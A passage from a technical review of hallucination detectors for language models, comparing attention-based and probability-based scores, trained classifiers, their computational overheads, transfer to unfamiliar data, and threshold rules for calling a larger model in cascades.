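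They do not classify van Dijk's divergence, the Laplacian eigenvalues or the maximum in DRAGIN and AttenHScore, but the formulas show where these belong. The divergence can be computed from a row's entropy, and the eigenvalues from sink scores. The maximum over later tokens is taken across weights from different rows, so it needs final weights, as a sink score does. AttenHScore's attention factor is therefore among the measures that take more computation over a finished text, even though, as an earlier section argued, it may contribute little to the score.

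### Measured overheads

Volodichev and colleagues first timed single attention layers on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The fused and lookup statistics together added 1% to 30% to a layer's running time. Including the sink scores raised the overhead to between 16% and 87%.

Attention is only part of a model's work, so the overhead for a whole model can be smaller. The next test computed the statistics behind Lookback Lens, LLM-Check, RAUQ, INTRYGUE and SinkProbe for every head and layer, one text at a time, on an H100 graphics processor:

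| Model | Added time, 2,000 tokens | Added time, 35,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 170% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 1.4% |

Little of the 170% comes from attention. The surrounding Python code adds a fixed 47 milliseconds to each pass through Qwen3-0.6B and 60 milliseconds to each pass through Qwen3-8B. On a few short texts, the total time for Qwen3-8B rose from 33 to 108 milliseconds, while the graphics processor's working time rose only from 13 to 18 milliseconds. A compiled version of the code could remove most of the difference. Even now, a pass of Qwen3-0.6B over 2,000 tokens takes less than 100 milliseconds with all the statistics.

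On long texts, the new kernels add much less time and memory than storing the attention weights. For a 785-token answer in a 7,200-token text, they added 53 milliseconds and 23 MB to a pass through Qwen3-8B, while storing the weights one layer at a time added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GB. The kernels were also more accurate, because the usual method rounds each weight before adding it to the sum. The Qwen3 models could read the full contexts in TRIVIA+, so ReDeEP's failures there come from how it stores attention, not from using attention itself.

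Vazhentsev and colleagues report a much smaller overhead of 0.3% for RAUQ. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 1.16 seconds per answer without RAUQ and 1.17 seconds with it, running on one H100 and answering one question at a time. The maximum answer length ranged from 3 to 256 tokens, depending on the dataset. The difference is tiny compared with the variation between answers, which was about 0.45 seconds both with and without RAUQ. Semantic entropy took 6.40 seconds because the model has to generate several more answers.

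RAUQ's own arithmetic takes little time, given the 0.3% overhead. But if the 1.16-second baseline already used an attention implementation that stores the weights, the comparison leaves out the time lost by giving up a fused kernel. That loss would also be larger on a server that handles many long requests at once than in a test on single short questions.

### What the attention statistics add

To find out whether the statistics are worth collecting, Volodichev and colleagues had Qwen3 models read a supplied text, a question and an answer that had already been written, usually by another model. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting signals to predict whether the text supported the answer. People had labelled the answers in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. HaluBench combines six datasets, and some of its false answers come from a model that was told to produce them. The AUROCs for the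 smallest and largest Qwen3 models were:

| Signals | RAGTruth, 0.6B | RAGTruth, 8B | HaluBench, 0.6B | HaluBench, 8B | TRIVIA+, 0.6B | TRIVIA+, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.654 | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.703 |
| Cheap attention statistics | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.660 | 0.642 | 0.645 |
| Both of the above | 0.852 | 0.859 | 0.663 | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.707 |
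| Sink scores from all heads | 0.866 | 0.880 | 0.801 | 0.877 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
| Internal vectors | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.846 | 0.775 | 0.804 |
| Sink scores and internal vectors | 0.866 | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.881 | 0.796 | 0.824 |

This is a fairly direct test of whether attention adds anything to probability, and the answer depends on the benchmark. The fused and lookup statistics, which take little compute, raised the AUROC by about 0.09 on RAGTruth but by no more than 0.013 on HaluBench and TRIVIA+. False answers in RAGTruth tend to be longer, and the number of characters alone had an AUROC of 0.720, so length may explain some, but not all, of the signal on that benchmark. On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, a classifier given only the words of the answer had AUROCs of 0.663 and 0.658, about as good as these attention statistics.

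Sink scores did much better, which is a reason to compute every score twice. But the model's internal vectors did nearly as well in most cases, and every pass through the model already produces them. Combining sink scores with internal vectors gave the best AUROC on HaluBench and TRIVIA+, up to 0.035 higher than internal vectors alone.

Volodichev and colleagues also compared classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that get flagged. Adding attention improved F1 significantly in 6 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model, but that count combines classifiers that started with different inputs. When the classifier already had both output probabilities and internal vectors, adding the low-compute attention statistics did not significantly improve F1 in any combination.

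In a separate test, researchers ran Qwen3-8B on answers from the six parts of HaluBench and scored the answers with published attention methods. RAUQ, which needs no labels, had an average AUROC of 0.66, ranging from 0.52 on questions about financial reports to 0.85 on HaluEval. A simplified Lookback Lens lost an average of 0.15 AUROC on new subjects, falling to 0.51, little better than guessing. RAUQ was designed to score a model's own answers, so this test may understate how well it does that.

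### Tools for reading a model's internals

vLLM users have several ways to get at internal data, and most of them still leave out attention weights. Since version 0.18.0, vLLM has been able to save internal vectors from chosen layers. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, notes that this covers only the tokens of the prompt, so it cannot follow an answer as the model writes it. DMI, a separate tool, also records queries, keys and final logits, and it does so during generation. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares the two and points out that neither can capture attention weights from a fused kernel.

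Queries and keys are enough to reconstruct the weights, though. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that saves the queries and keys for selected layers and recomputes the attention of chosen heads after the model has run. For Qwen3-0.6B, the queries and keys of all layers take about 0.34 GB for 2,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the full tables, and their size grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The paper describes the slowdown during generation as small but gives no figure, and it advises developers to capture as little as possible. Another plug-in, glassbox, extracts summary signals from attention while the model runs.

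### Cheap scores and early scores

A score that takes little compute can still be available too late to interrupt an answer. Token entropy is final before the model generates the token. Attention to the preceding token is final one step later, when the model processes the new token. A sink score or AttenHScore's maximum can change with every later token.

RAUQ takes little compute, but its score is available only after the answer is finished, unless the heads are fixed in advance. A running version could use the best head so far. If a different head became the best at the fiftieth token, however, the software would have to recompute the confidence of all the earlier tokens, and an answer that had looked safe might then look suspect. Van Dijk's divergence is available at every step, but the classifier uses its average over the answer, so an early reading is provisional.

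The kernels of Volodichev and colleagues have the same limitation for a different reason. They process a complete answer in one call, so for now the method can check an answer quickly, but only after it is finished. Computing the fused statistics token by token is possible in principle, since the running totals from separate blocks can be merged, but it would require a new kernel, which the researchers have not written.

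*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a trained detector that comes closer to detecting hallucinations early with little added computation. The detector reads the internal vectors of all layers and updates its risk estimate at every token. It has fewer than 1.4 million parameters of its own and adds less than 1.2% to the running time in the paper's tests. The published algorithm returns the combined score only at the end, but a system could act on the estimates as they arrive.

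An early warning saves more time when the answer is long. In the RAUQ tests, the average answer took just over a second, so stopping halfway would have saved about half a second. Zhao and colleagues lose little time by waiting for the small model to finish, because its answers are short. Waiting for a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens to finish could waste minutes.

### Models with few full attention layers

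Some small models now use full attention in only a minority of their layers. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to recent tokens (the last 1,024 in the 4-billion-parameter version). Qwen3.5 9B replaces three of every four attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. IBM's hybrid Granite 4.0 models have nine recurrent layers for every attention layer.

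A sliding attention window affects the lookback ratio more than RAUQ. RAUQ uses attention to the preceding token, which is always inside the window. Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests included GPT-OSS 20B, in which half of the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The lookback ratio is affected more because a long prompt gradually moves out of the window, and so does the start marker that usually serves as the main attention sink. The kernels of Volodichev and colleagues run windowed layers without collecting statistics.

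Recurrent layers have no attention weights. A 40-layer model with Granite's proportions has four attention layers, and only one or two of them would fall in the middle third that RAUQ uses. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients could replace attention in such models, since the substitution barely changed RAUQ's accuracy in their tests. But computing these gradients takes repeated extra passes through the model, which would remove most of RAUQ's computational advantage. Generation probabilities are still available, because all of these models end each step with a softmax over the vocabulary.

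## Comparison with trained detectors

Zhao and colleagues did not compare AttenHScore with any trained detector, so their results cannot show whether a classifier trained on labelled examples would detect hallucinations better using the same signals. Studies of related scores suggest that it would on the kinds of question it was trained on, but that it would often lose this advantage on new kinds.

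### How a trained detector is built

Researchers first have a model answer a set of questions, anywhere from several hundred to tens of thousands. They label each answer right or wrong, by hand or with another language model, and record a list of numbers, called features, from the computation behind it. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the features. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

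$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Learned weights help when features respond to errors in opposite directions. Suppose one attention head gives −1 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones, while another gives −2 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The average is −1.5 either way, so a formula that averages the heads can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Logistic regression with weights of −1 and 1 and a constant of 0 can, because it gives right answers a 27% chance of being wrong and wrong answers a 73% chance.

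Trained detectors differ mainly in their inputs. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) and *Shed-Hd* (Vathul, Lee and colleagues, 2025) use token probabilities, while Lookback Lens and SinkProbe use attention weights. Many other detectors, known as probes, use the model's internal vectors, usually called hidden states. A detector can also be a separate language model that takes only the small model's finished text as input.

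### The same attention feature with and without labels

Binkowski and colleagues came close to a controlled comparison when they tested the attention score from LLM-Check in two forms. The fixed score averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself over every head and layer. The trained version gives logistic regression a separate value for each head, 672 of them in Llama-3.2 3B. Another language model labelled the answers, with some manual checks. The researchers trained each classifier on four fifths of a dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for all five parts. The AUROCs for Llama-3.2 3B were:

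| Dataset | Fixed score | Classifier, same feature | Lookback Lens | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.743 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 0.702 | 0.809 | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| TriviaQA | 0.672 | 0.789 | 0.811 | 0.835 |
| Natural Questions | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.637 | 0.739 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.741 | 0.785 |

The full test covered seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The classifier beat the fixed score in all 28 combinations, by an average of 0.093 (range 0.041 to 0.151). Replacing self-attention with SinkProbe's features, the ten largest sink scores in each head, added only about 0.03 more. Fitting a classifier therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement from the fixed score to SinkProbe, and a better attention feature accounted for the rest.

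SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, but its lead over the best alternative was usually about 1%. On TruthfulQA, the standard deviation of its AUROC across fifths of the data was larger than that, at 0.04 to 0.06. The evidence that a classifier helps is much stronger than the evidence that sink scores are its best input.

Labels may not explain the whole gain, because the fixed score also gives every head the same weight. Vazhentsev and colleagues improved this score by selecting heads without labels. Applying the same selection to the fixed score would show how much of the 0.093 gain depends on labelled answers.

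Lookback Lens's AUROC of 0.811 to 0.868 on TriviaQA is also surprising, because the lookback ratio should show when a model neglects a supplied passage, and on TriviaQA the models answered from memory. Like van Dijk's classifier, Lookback Lens may have learned to recognise the questions that each model tends to get wrong.

### Classifiers that read token probabilities

For each token in an answer, HALT records the token's log-probability, those of 19 likely alternatives, and five derived numbers, including the entropy among the alternatives and the token's rank. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters reads this sequence in both directions. It averages its internal vectors at the 15% of positions where they are longest and uses the result to estimate the probability of a hallucination.

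HALT is based on the idea that the pattern of uncertainty matters as well as its amount. Token probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 give the same perplexity in any order, but HALT can distinguish an early dip from a late one.

Shapiro and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for detecting wrong answers and the F1 for recognising right ones. Using log-probabilities from Llama-3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.670 across ten types of task. With only the probability of each token in the answer, it scored 0.593. A classifier given summary statistics instead of the sequence scored 0.430, perplexity scored 0.340, and the best fixed score reached 0.480.

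These comparisons probably exaggerate the weakness of the simpler methods. All of them scored below 0.507, the score expected from assigning labels at random in the right proportions. A bad threshold could cause this even if a method's ranking of the answers were useful. Shapiro and colleagues applied one threshold to all ten types of task, although the share of hallucinated answers varied from about 30% to 95%.

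AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no threshold, and HALT's advantage is smaller by that measure. On RAGTruth, HALT scored 0.707, compared with 0.663 for the entropy among the alternative tokens. On FAVA-Annotation, HALT scored 0.613, compared with 0.682 for LLM-Check's fixed attention score.

Most of HALT's tests also used answers written by other models. The software ran each labelled answer through Llama and recorded the probability Llama assigned to it. This measures how improbable the text is under Llama, which may differ from Llama's uncertainty about its own answers. In a smaller test on text Llama generated itself, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD, but only 0.65 on CoQA and 0.59 on a summary dataset.

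ShED-HD is a smaller detector of the same kind, with about 650,000 parameters. It takes as input the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at each of the first 64 positions in an answer. Vathul and colleagues built it for Llama-3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on phones, and used GPT-4o to label roughly 22,000 training answers.

Neither HALT nor ShED-HD works in real time as published, because both read the answer backwards as well as forwards. A version of HALT that read only forwards scored 0.600 instead of 0.670, so a real-time version would still have much of the signal. ShED-HD gave the most weight to positions near the start of an answer, which is also encouraging for real-time use. But neither study tested its detector on unfinished answers.

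### Results on unfamiliar data

Most tests of trained detectors use new answers from a familiar dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested what happens when the dataset is new. They compared RAUQ with seven trained detectors on ten datasets, using answers from Llama-3.1 8B. In one condition, each detector trained on examples from the dataset used to test it. In the other, it trained on the nine other datasets. The average PRRs were:

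| Detector | Main input | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | Attention | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Sheeps | Internal vectors | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD+MSP | Internal vectors and answer probability | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| MIND | Internal vectors | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| SAPLMA | Internal vectors | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| Factoscope | Internal vectors | 0.194 | 0.026 |
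| RAUQ (training-free) | Attention and token probabilities | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity (training-free) | Token probabilities | 0.385 | 0.385 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues describe RAUQ as slightly behind the trained detectors on familiar data. That is a fair description of its average PRR, which was higher than that of two of the seven detectors and 0.106 below the best. But on GSM8K, RAUQ had a PRR of 0.323, compared with 0.604 for Sheeps, so labelled examples can help a great deal on a particular task.

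On new datasets, every trained detector scored well below RAUQ, and also below plain perplexity. TAD's result is especially informative because TAD shares RAUQ's central idea of using attention to carry uncertainty from one token to the next, but learns how to do this from labelled answers instead of using a fixed rule. TAD's PRR was 0.106 higher than RAUQ's on familiar data but 0.212 lower on new data.

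RAUQ's score on CNN/DailyMail, one of the ten datasets, is uncertain, as an earlier section explained. Using the lower published figure would reduce RAUQ's average to 0.403 but would not change the conclusion.

The test is harsh, since a detector might be trained on questions and summaries and then tested on translations. Even so, some trained detectors beat RAUQ on particular new datasets. Sheeps had a PRR of 0.410 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.364 for RAUQ, and SATRMD+MSP scored higher than RAUQ on CNN/DailyMail and MMLU.

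Vathul and colleagues tested ShED-HD on a milder change, from one set of factual questions to another. Its average macro-F1 over three datasets fell from 0.690 to 0.666, while a probe that read one internal vector near the end of the answer fell from 0.693 to 0.614. The sequence of entropies used by ShED-HD therefore transferred better than the internal vector. They did not test perplexity or average entropy, so it is unclear whether ShED-HD would have beaten these fixed formulas.

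Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, changed both the language and the dataset. They used six models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small neural network on roughly 600 answers at a time. The test data were TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions. Averaging the AUROCs over the six models gives:

| Training data | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
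|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.650 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.584 | 0.745 | 0.699 |
| HalluScore | 0.588 | 0.676 | 0.681 |

Changing the language between training and testing usually lowered performance more than changing the dataset. Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did slightly better on HalluScore than those trained on HalluScore, perhaps because HalluScore contains few correct answers to learn from. Results also differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. A detector trained on English answers had an AUROC of 0.780 on Arabic answers from Phi-4-mini, but only 0.433 on those from SILMA 9B.

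These figures may be optimistic for a system that judges one answer at a time. In the tests that changed language, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the new features using the whole test set. This rescaling needs no labels, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language.

Alansari and colleagues found that features from internal vectors gave the strongest and most consistent results, while probability features were the least consistent. This seems to contradict ShED-HD, but the two studies used different inputs. Alansari and colleagues measured how much the internal vectors changed between layers, whereas Vathul and colleagues' probe used the vector itself. Alansari and colleagues also summarized the probabilities, for example by taking the lowest peak probability in an answer, which discards most of the sequence that ShED-HD uses. How a detector represents a signal may affect transfer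 as much as which signal it uses.

HALT's training data covered four types of task: chat, question answering, summaries, and turning structured data into text. The other six were mostly kinds of reasoning. Averaging the published macro-F1 scores within each group shows how well the detectors transferred:

| Detector | Four training tasks | Six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed score | 0.435 | 0.433 |
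| Text classifier | 0.627 | 0.514 |
| HALT with Llama-3.1 8B | 0.685 | 0.660 |
| HALT with Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.678 | 0.475 |

The text classifier is ModernBERT, a 150-million-parameter language model that Shapiro and colleagues trained on the same labelled answers. They conclude that log-probabilities transfer better than text. Only the Llama results support this. The two versions of HALT performed almost equally on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones the Qwen version did worse than the text classifier and only slightly better than the best fixed score.

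Part of Llama's advantage may come from tuning. Shapiro and colleagues chose HALT's settings using Llama and a validation set that covered all ten types of task, including the six absent from training. They acknowledge this and avoid calling the test "zero-shot". Some fixed scores beat HALT on individual tasks. On code generation, for example, the entropy among alternative tokens scored 0.667, compared with 0.477 for HALT with Llama.

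*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) provides an independent test of RAUQ on speech models. The researchers looked for invented content in transcripts from Qwen-2-Audio and the 3-billion-parameter Voxtral. They trained logistic regression on attention features, including a version of the lookback ratio for audio, from 40,000 transcripts of parliamentary speeches. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.03 on the parliamentary speeches, which is the share of those transcripts that contain hallucinations.

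On new parliamentary speeches, the classifiers using all the attention features scored 0.58 for Qwen and 0.69 for Voxtral, while RAUQ scored 0.47 and 0.32. Average token entropy scored 0.49 and 0.44, so RAUQ's use of attention brought no benefit by this measure.

The results changed on recordings of telephone conversations. With Qwen, perplexity did best at 0.69, while RAUQ scored 0.61 and the classifiers scored between 0.59 and 0.61. With Voxtral, the classifiers still matched or beat RAUQ, and the best, which used only 99 features, reached 0.64 compared with RAUQ's 0.52. Using fewer features slightly reduced accuracy on familiar speech but improved it on the new recordings, which suggests that the classifiers with more features had partly learned peculiarities of their training data.

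Classifiers trained on transcripts did much worse on translation, scoring 0.15 for Qwen and 0.08 for Voxtral, below RAUQ's 0.25 and 0.16. Classifiers trained on translations scored 0.44 for both models. Depending on the feature, only 8% to 32% of the 50 most useful heads were the same for both tasks. Waldendorf and colleagues note that this low overlap may exaggerate the difference between the tasks, because a classifier can choose different heads that carry the same information. They also used different rules to label errors in transcripts and translations, which may explain some of the poor transfer.

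The learned thresholds also failed because they flagged too many outputs. On the telephone recordings, about 21% of Qwen's transcripts contained hallucinations by the study's labelling rule, but the classifiers flagged 67% to 79%. On translations, the rule labelled 5% as hallucinations, but the classifiers trained on transcripts flagged 84% to 90%. A cascade with these thresholds would send most inputs to the larger model.

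### Natural and synthetic errors

Some datasets obtain wrong answers by telling a language model to write them. Each label then comes almost free, but the errors may have a recognisable style that ordinary mistakes lack. The question-answering part of HaluEval works this way. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* compared it with RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, in which the errors arose naturally. The F1 scores for detecting wrong answers included:

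| Detector | HaluEval (synthetic) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

Mistral was trained on labelled examples from each dataset. The judge received only instructions, and SelfCheckGPT compared each answer with three additional generated answers. Every detector in the study scored at least 0.825 on the synthetic errors but no higher than 0.694 on natural ones, including those in a fourth dataset.

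The difference in F1 is partly due to how common errors are in each dataset. Half of the HaluEval answers are wrong, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+, so a detector that was equally good on both datasets would still score lower on TRIVIA+.

The published precision and recall can be used to correct for this. From HaluEval to TRIVIA+, the share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 87% to 82%, and the share of right answers that it flagged rose from 24% to 29%. For Mistral, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 99% to 77%, and the share of right answers flagged rose from 0.1% to 30%. The natural errors in TRIVIA+ were somewhat harder for the judge to detect and much harder for the trained detector.

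Longer source texts explain only part of Mistral's decline. Its F1 was 0.725 on TRIVIA+ examples with less than 1,000 characters of context, a length closer to HaluEval's. Another likely cause is that Mistral learned to recognise the style of deliberately written errors. The study found that numerical representations of these errors formed a visibly separate group, whereas those of natural errors were mixed with those of correct answers.

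This comparison did not include classifiers based on token probabilities or attention weights. Synthetic errors may also be easier for those classifiers to detect, because text that another model deliberately wrote to be wrong may produce unusual probabilities or attention weights for reasons unrelated to its truth. HALT's training data included HaluEval answers. Binkowski and colleagues also used HaluEval questions but had each model write its own answers, so SinkProbe's AUROCs of 0.846 to 0.890 on those questions are for detecting natural errors.

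### The cost of labels and refitting

Reliable labels are hard to get when annotators have to compare an answer with a long source text. The 18 annotators for TRIVIA+ had two rounds of training, but individually they were still right only about 77% of the time, so each sentence was given between two and six labels.

A language model can label answers more cheaply than people can. On TRIVIA+, labels from a commercial model matched the final human labels 74.9% of the time. Training Mistral on the model's labels instead of the human ones lowered its F1 only from 0.663 to 0.643. The model's labels were more misleading when used for testing. With three examples added to its instructions, the language-model judge had an F1 of 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against the model's labels. Those labels appear to come from the same judge without the examples, so the higher score mostly reflects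 agreement between two versions of one judge.

A detector generally has to be retrained for each new model, even for the same task. Applying the Llama version of HALT to log-probabilities from Qwen reduced its macro-F1 from 0.670 to 0.540, close to the 0.507 expected from random labels. Retraining takes only minutes on one graphics processor and can reuse the old labelled answers by running them through the new model. A detector such as SinkProbe, which is meant to judge a model's own answers, would ideally be retrained on newly labelled answers from each new model.

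A trained detector estimates the probability of error, which gives users a starting point for choosing a threshold. RAUQ and AttenHScore produce scores that can't be read as probabilities of error. Their formulas need no labels, but users still have to check some answers to find out how many errors a given threshold will catch.

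## Setting a threshold and calling a larger model

To use a hallucination score, a system compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system gives the user the small model's answer. Otherwise, it can decline to answer, search for documents and try again (as DRAGIN does), or pass the question to a larger model.

The best threshold depends on what each outcome costs. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns separate dollar costs to a mistake, a delay and a refusal to answer. If a wrong answer costs a business $1 and a refusal costs $0.30, the system should refuse whenever the chance of error is above 30%. If the small model has a 50% chance of being wrong on a question and a larger model has a 20% chance, calling the larger model is worth up to $0.30, because it lowers the expected cost of error from $0.50 to $0.20.

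AttenHScore does not give the probabilities of error that these rules need, so Zhao and colleagues derive the threshold from the scores themselves.

### AttenHScore's running mean

The system keeps the small model's answers to the first five questions, whatever their scores, and takes the mean of those scores as its initial threshold. From the sixth question on, it calls the larger model if the new score reaches the threshold. It then resets the threshold to the mean of all the scores so far, including the new one.

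Suppose the first five scores are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.40. Four similar questions follow, and then four harder ones whose scores are 0.5 higher:

| Question | Score | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | keep |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.38 | call |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.41 | keep |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.39 | call |
| 10 (harder) | 0.8 | 0.40 | call |
| 11 (harder) | 1.1 | 0.44 | call |
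| 12 (harder) | 0.7 | 0.50 | call |
| 13 (harder) | 1.0 | 0.52 | call |

The system calls the larger model for half of the easier questions. Because the threshold is the mean score, that share depends on the shape of the score distribution, not on how many answers are wrong. If the scores are spread symmetrically around the mean, about half exceed it. If most are low and a few are high, fewer do (37% for an exponential distribution). Doubling every score would also double the threshold, so the system would make the same decisions.

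A small model that is wrong 5% of the time may therefore call the larger model as often as one that is wrong 50% of the time. If both made calls for 40% of their answers, most of the first model's calls would be unnecessary. The second model would still return at least 10 wrong answers in every 100, even with a perfect detector.

Zhao and colleagues defend the rule as a benchmark that adapts to each model's typical performance. A weak model has higher scores on average, so it gets a higher threshold. This is a sensible way to find answers that are unusual for the model, but a weak model's typical answer may be wrong.

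The threshold also drifts upward if the harder questions continue with the same four scores, passing 0.7 after about 14 of them and 0.8 after about 36. The system then keeps half of the small model's answers again, including those that score 0.8, although a score of 0.5 triggered a call at question 9. A longer history slows the drift, but it also prolongs the calls to the larger model. After 1,000 easier questions, the threshold would take about 1,500 harder ones to reach 0.7, and the larger model would answer all of them.

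The threshold is a mean over the whole history, so it gives the oldest question as much weight as the newest, although Zhao and colleagues say it reflects a "recent stream of tasks". A mean over the last hundred questions would adapt at a steady speed. A percentile would control the call rate more directly, since calling the larger model whenever a score exceeds the 60th percentile of past scores produces a rate of about 40%. Neither change would control how many errors go undetected.

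### The cascade experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the complete system on MultiFieldQA-zh, a set of 200 Chinese questions about long documents. Vicuna 7B received ten retrieved passages for each question, and the system could call a larger model for at most 40% of the questions. The researchers repeated the test with nine larger models. They measured quality by F1, which here means the overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

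Before Vicuna answers, the system re-ranks the passages to put the most relevant first, because small models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. It judges relevance by how well the model can predict the question from each passage, using the formula $G$ described earlier. Re-ranking alone raised Vicuna's F1 from 13.25 to 16.62, but it takes extra computation because the model has to process the question once for every passage.

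If the system chose 40% of the questions at random, its expected F1 would be 60% of the small model's score plus 40% of the larger model's. With ERNIE-3.5, that is 0.6 × 16.62 + 0.4 × 25.12 = 20.0. The table compares this expectation with the published results:

| Larger model | Perplexity | Random, expected | Random, measured | Probability range | AttenHScore | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
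| ERNIE-3.5 | 17.82 | 20.0 | 21.05 | 22.33 | 24.91 | 25.12 |
| Qwen-Plus | 17.01 | 18.9 | 18.90 | 20.87 | 23.27 | 22.25 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 20.31 | 21.1 | 22.61 | 23.49 | 26.23 | 27.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.27 | 18.8 | 19.53 | 20.39 | 22.82 | 22.00 |
| Qwen-72B | 18.76 | 20.4 | 20.89 | 21.93 | 24.95 | 26.05 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 19.14 | 21.0 | 22.16 | 22.59 | 25.71 | 27.45 |
| Qwen2-57B | 18.02 | 19.5 | 20.28 | 21.62 | 23.69 | 23.90 |
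| R1-Llama-70B | 17.51 | 19.4 | 20.72 | 21.65 | 23.76 | 23.65 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 17.69 | 19.4 | 20.28 | 21.34 | 24.03 | 23.50 |

AttenHScore did best with every larger model, beating random calls by 3.0 to 4.4 points. With ERNIE-3.5, it closed 98% of the gap between the small model and the larger one. If it used its full allowance of calls, the questions it sent to ERNIE-3.5 gained 20.7 points on average, and the rest would have gained only 0.35.

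The random results are slightly odd because they matched or exceeded the expected value for all nine models, by 0.9 points on average, when chance should put some of them below it. The researchers may have drawn a single random set of questions and reused it for every model, which could have shifted all nine results in the same direction.

Perplexity did worse every time than calling the larger model at random, most likely because it ranked Vicuna's answers in the wrong order. It had done so on CoQA and SQuAD, where Vicuna also answered from a supplied text. The system would then have called the larger model to replace many of Vicuna's better answers and kept the worse ones.

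Answer length could produce this reversal, as it may have on those datasets. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found in tests with FLAN-T5 models that summing log-probabilities sends too many long answers to the larger model, while averaging them sends too many short ones. F1 penalises wordy answers, so replacing them with concise ones raises the score a lot. Calling the larger model for the longest 40% of answers would be a useful control.

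The reversal cannot be the whole explanation, though. The "probability range" column gives the average gap between the highest and lowest token probabilities. With Vicuna, this score had AUROCs of 0.313 on CoQA and 0.265 on SQuAD, as bad as perplexity's, yet in the cascade it beat random calls with all nine models. The lowest probability in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens is almost 0, so the score is close to the average top-token probability and should select much the same questions as perplexity. The methods may have differed in some other way, such as the number of calls, since 40% is only the maximum call rate and Zhao and colleagues do not report the actual rates. Perplexity's 17.82 with ERNIE-3.5 is what random selection would be expected to achieve with a call rate of only 14%.

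With four of the larger models, the cascade scored higher than the larger model alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that small models can match or beat large ones on some questions about retrieved text. Re-ranking could also explain the higher scores, because Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the larger models received re-ranked passages when tested alone. If those models did not, the cascade had better prompts. Re-ranking accounts for 3.37 of the 11.66 points between the original Vicuna and the complete system with ERNIE-3.5.

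These results all come from one small Chinese dataset and one small model trained mostly on English. They are encouraging for AttenHScore as a way to rank questions, but they include no comparison of the running mean with a fixed threshold.

### Errors that the larger model can correct

Detecting an error helps a cascade only if the larger model gets the question right. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, measured this. They paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family, and gave them multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system sent the larger model the questions with the smallest margin between the two most likely options. The study's AUROC measures how well a signal identifies errors that the larger model corrected.

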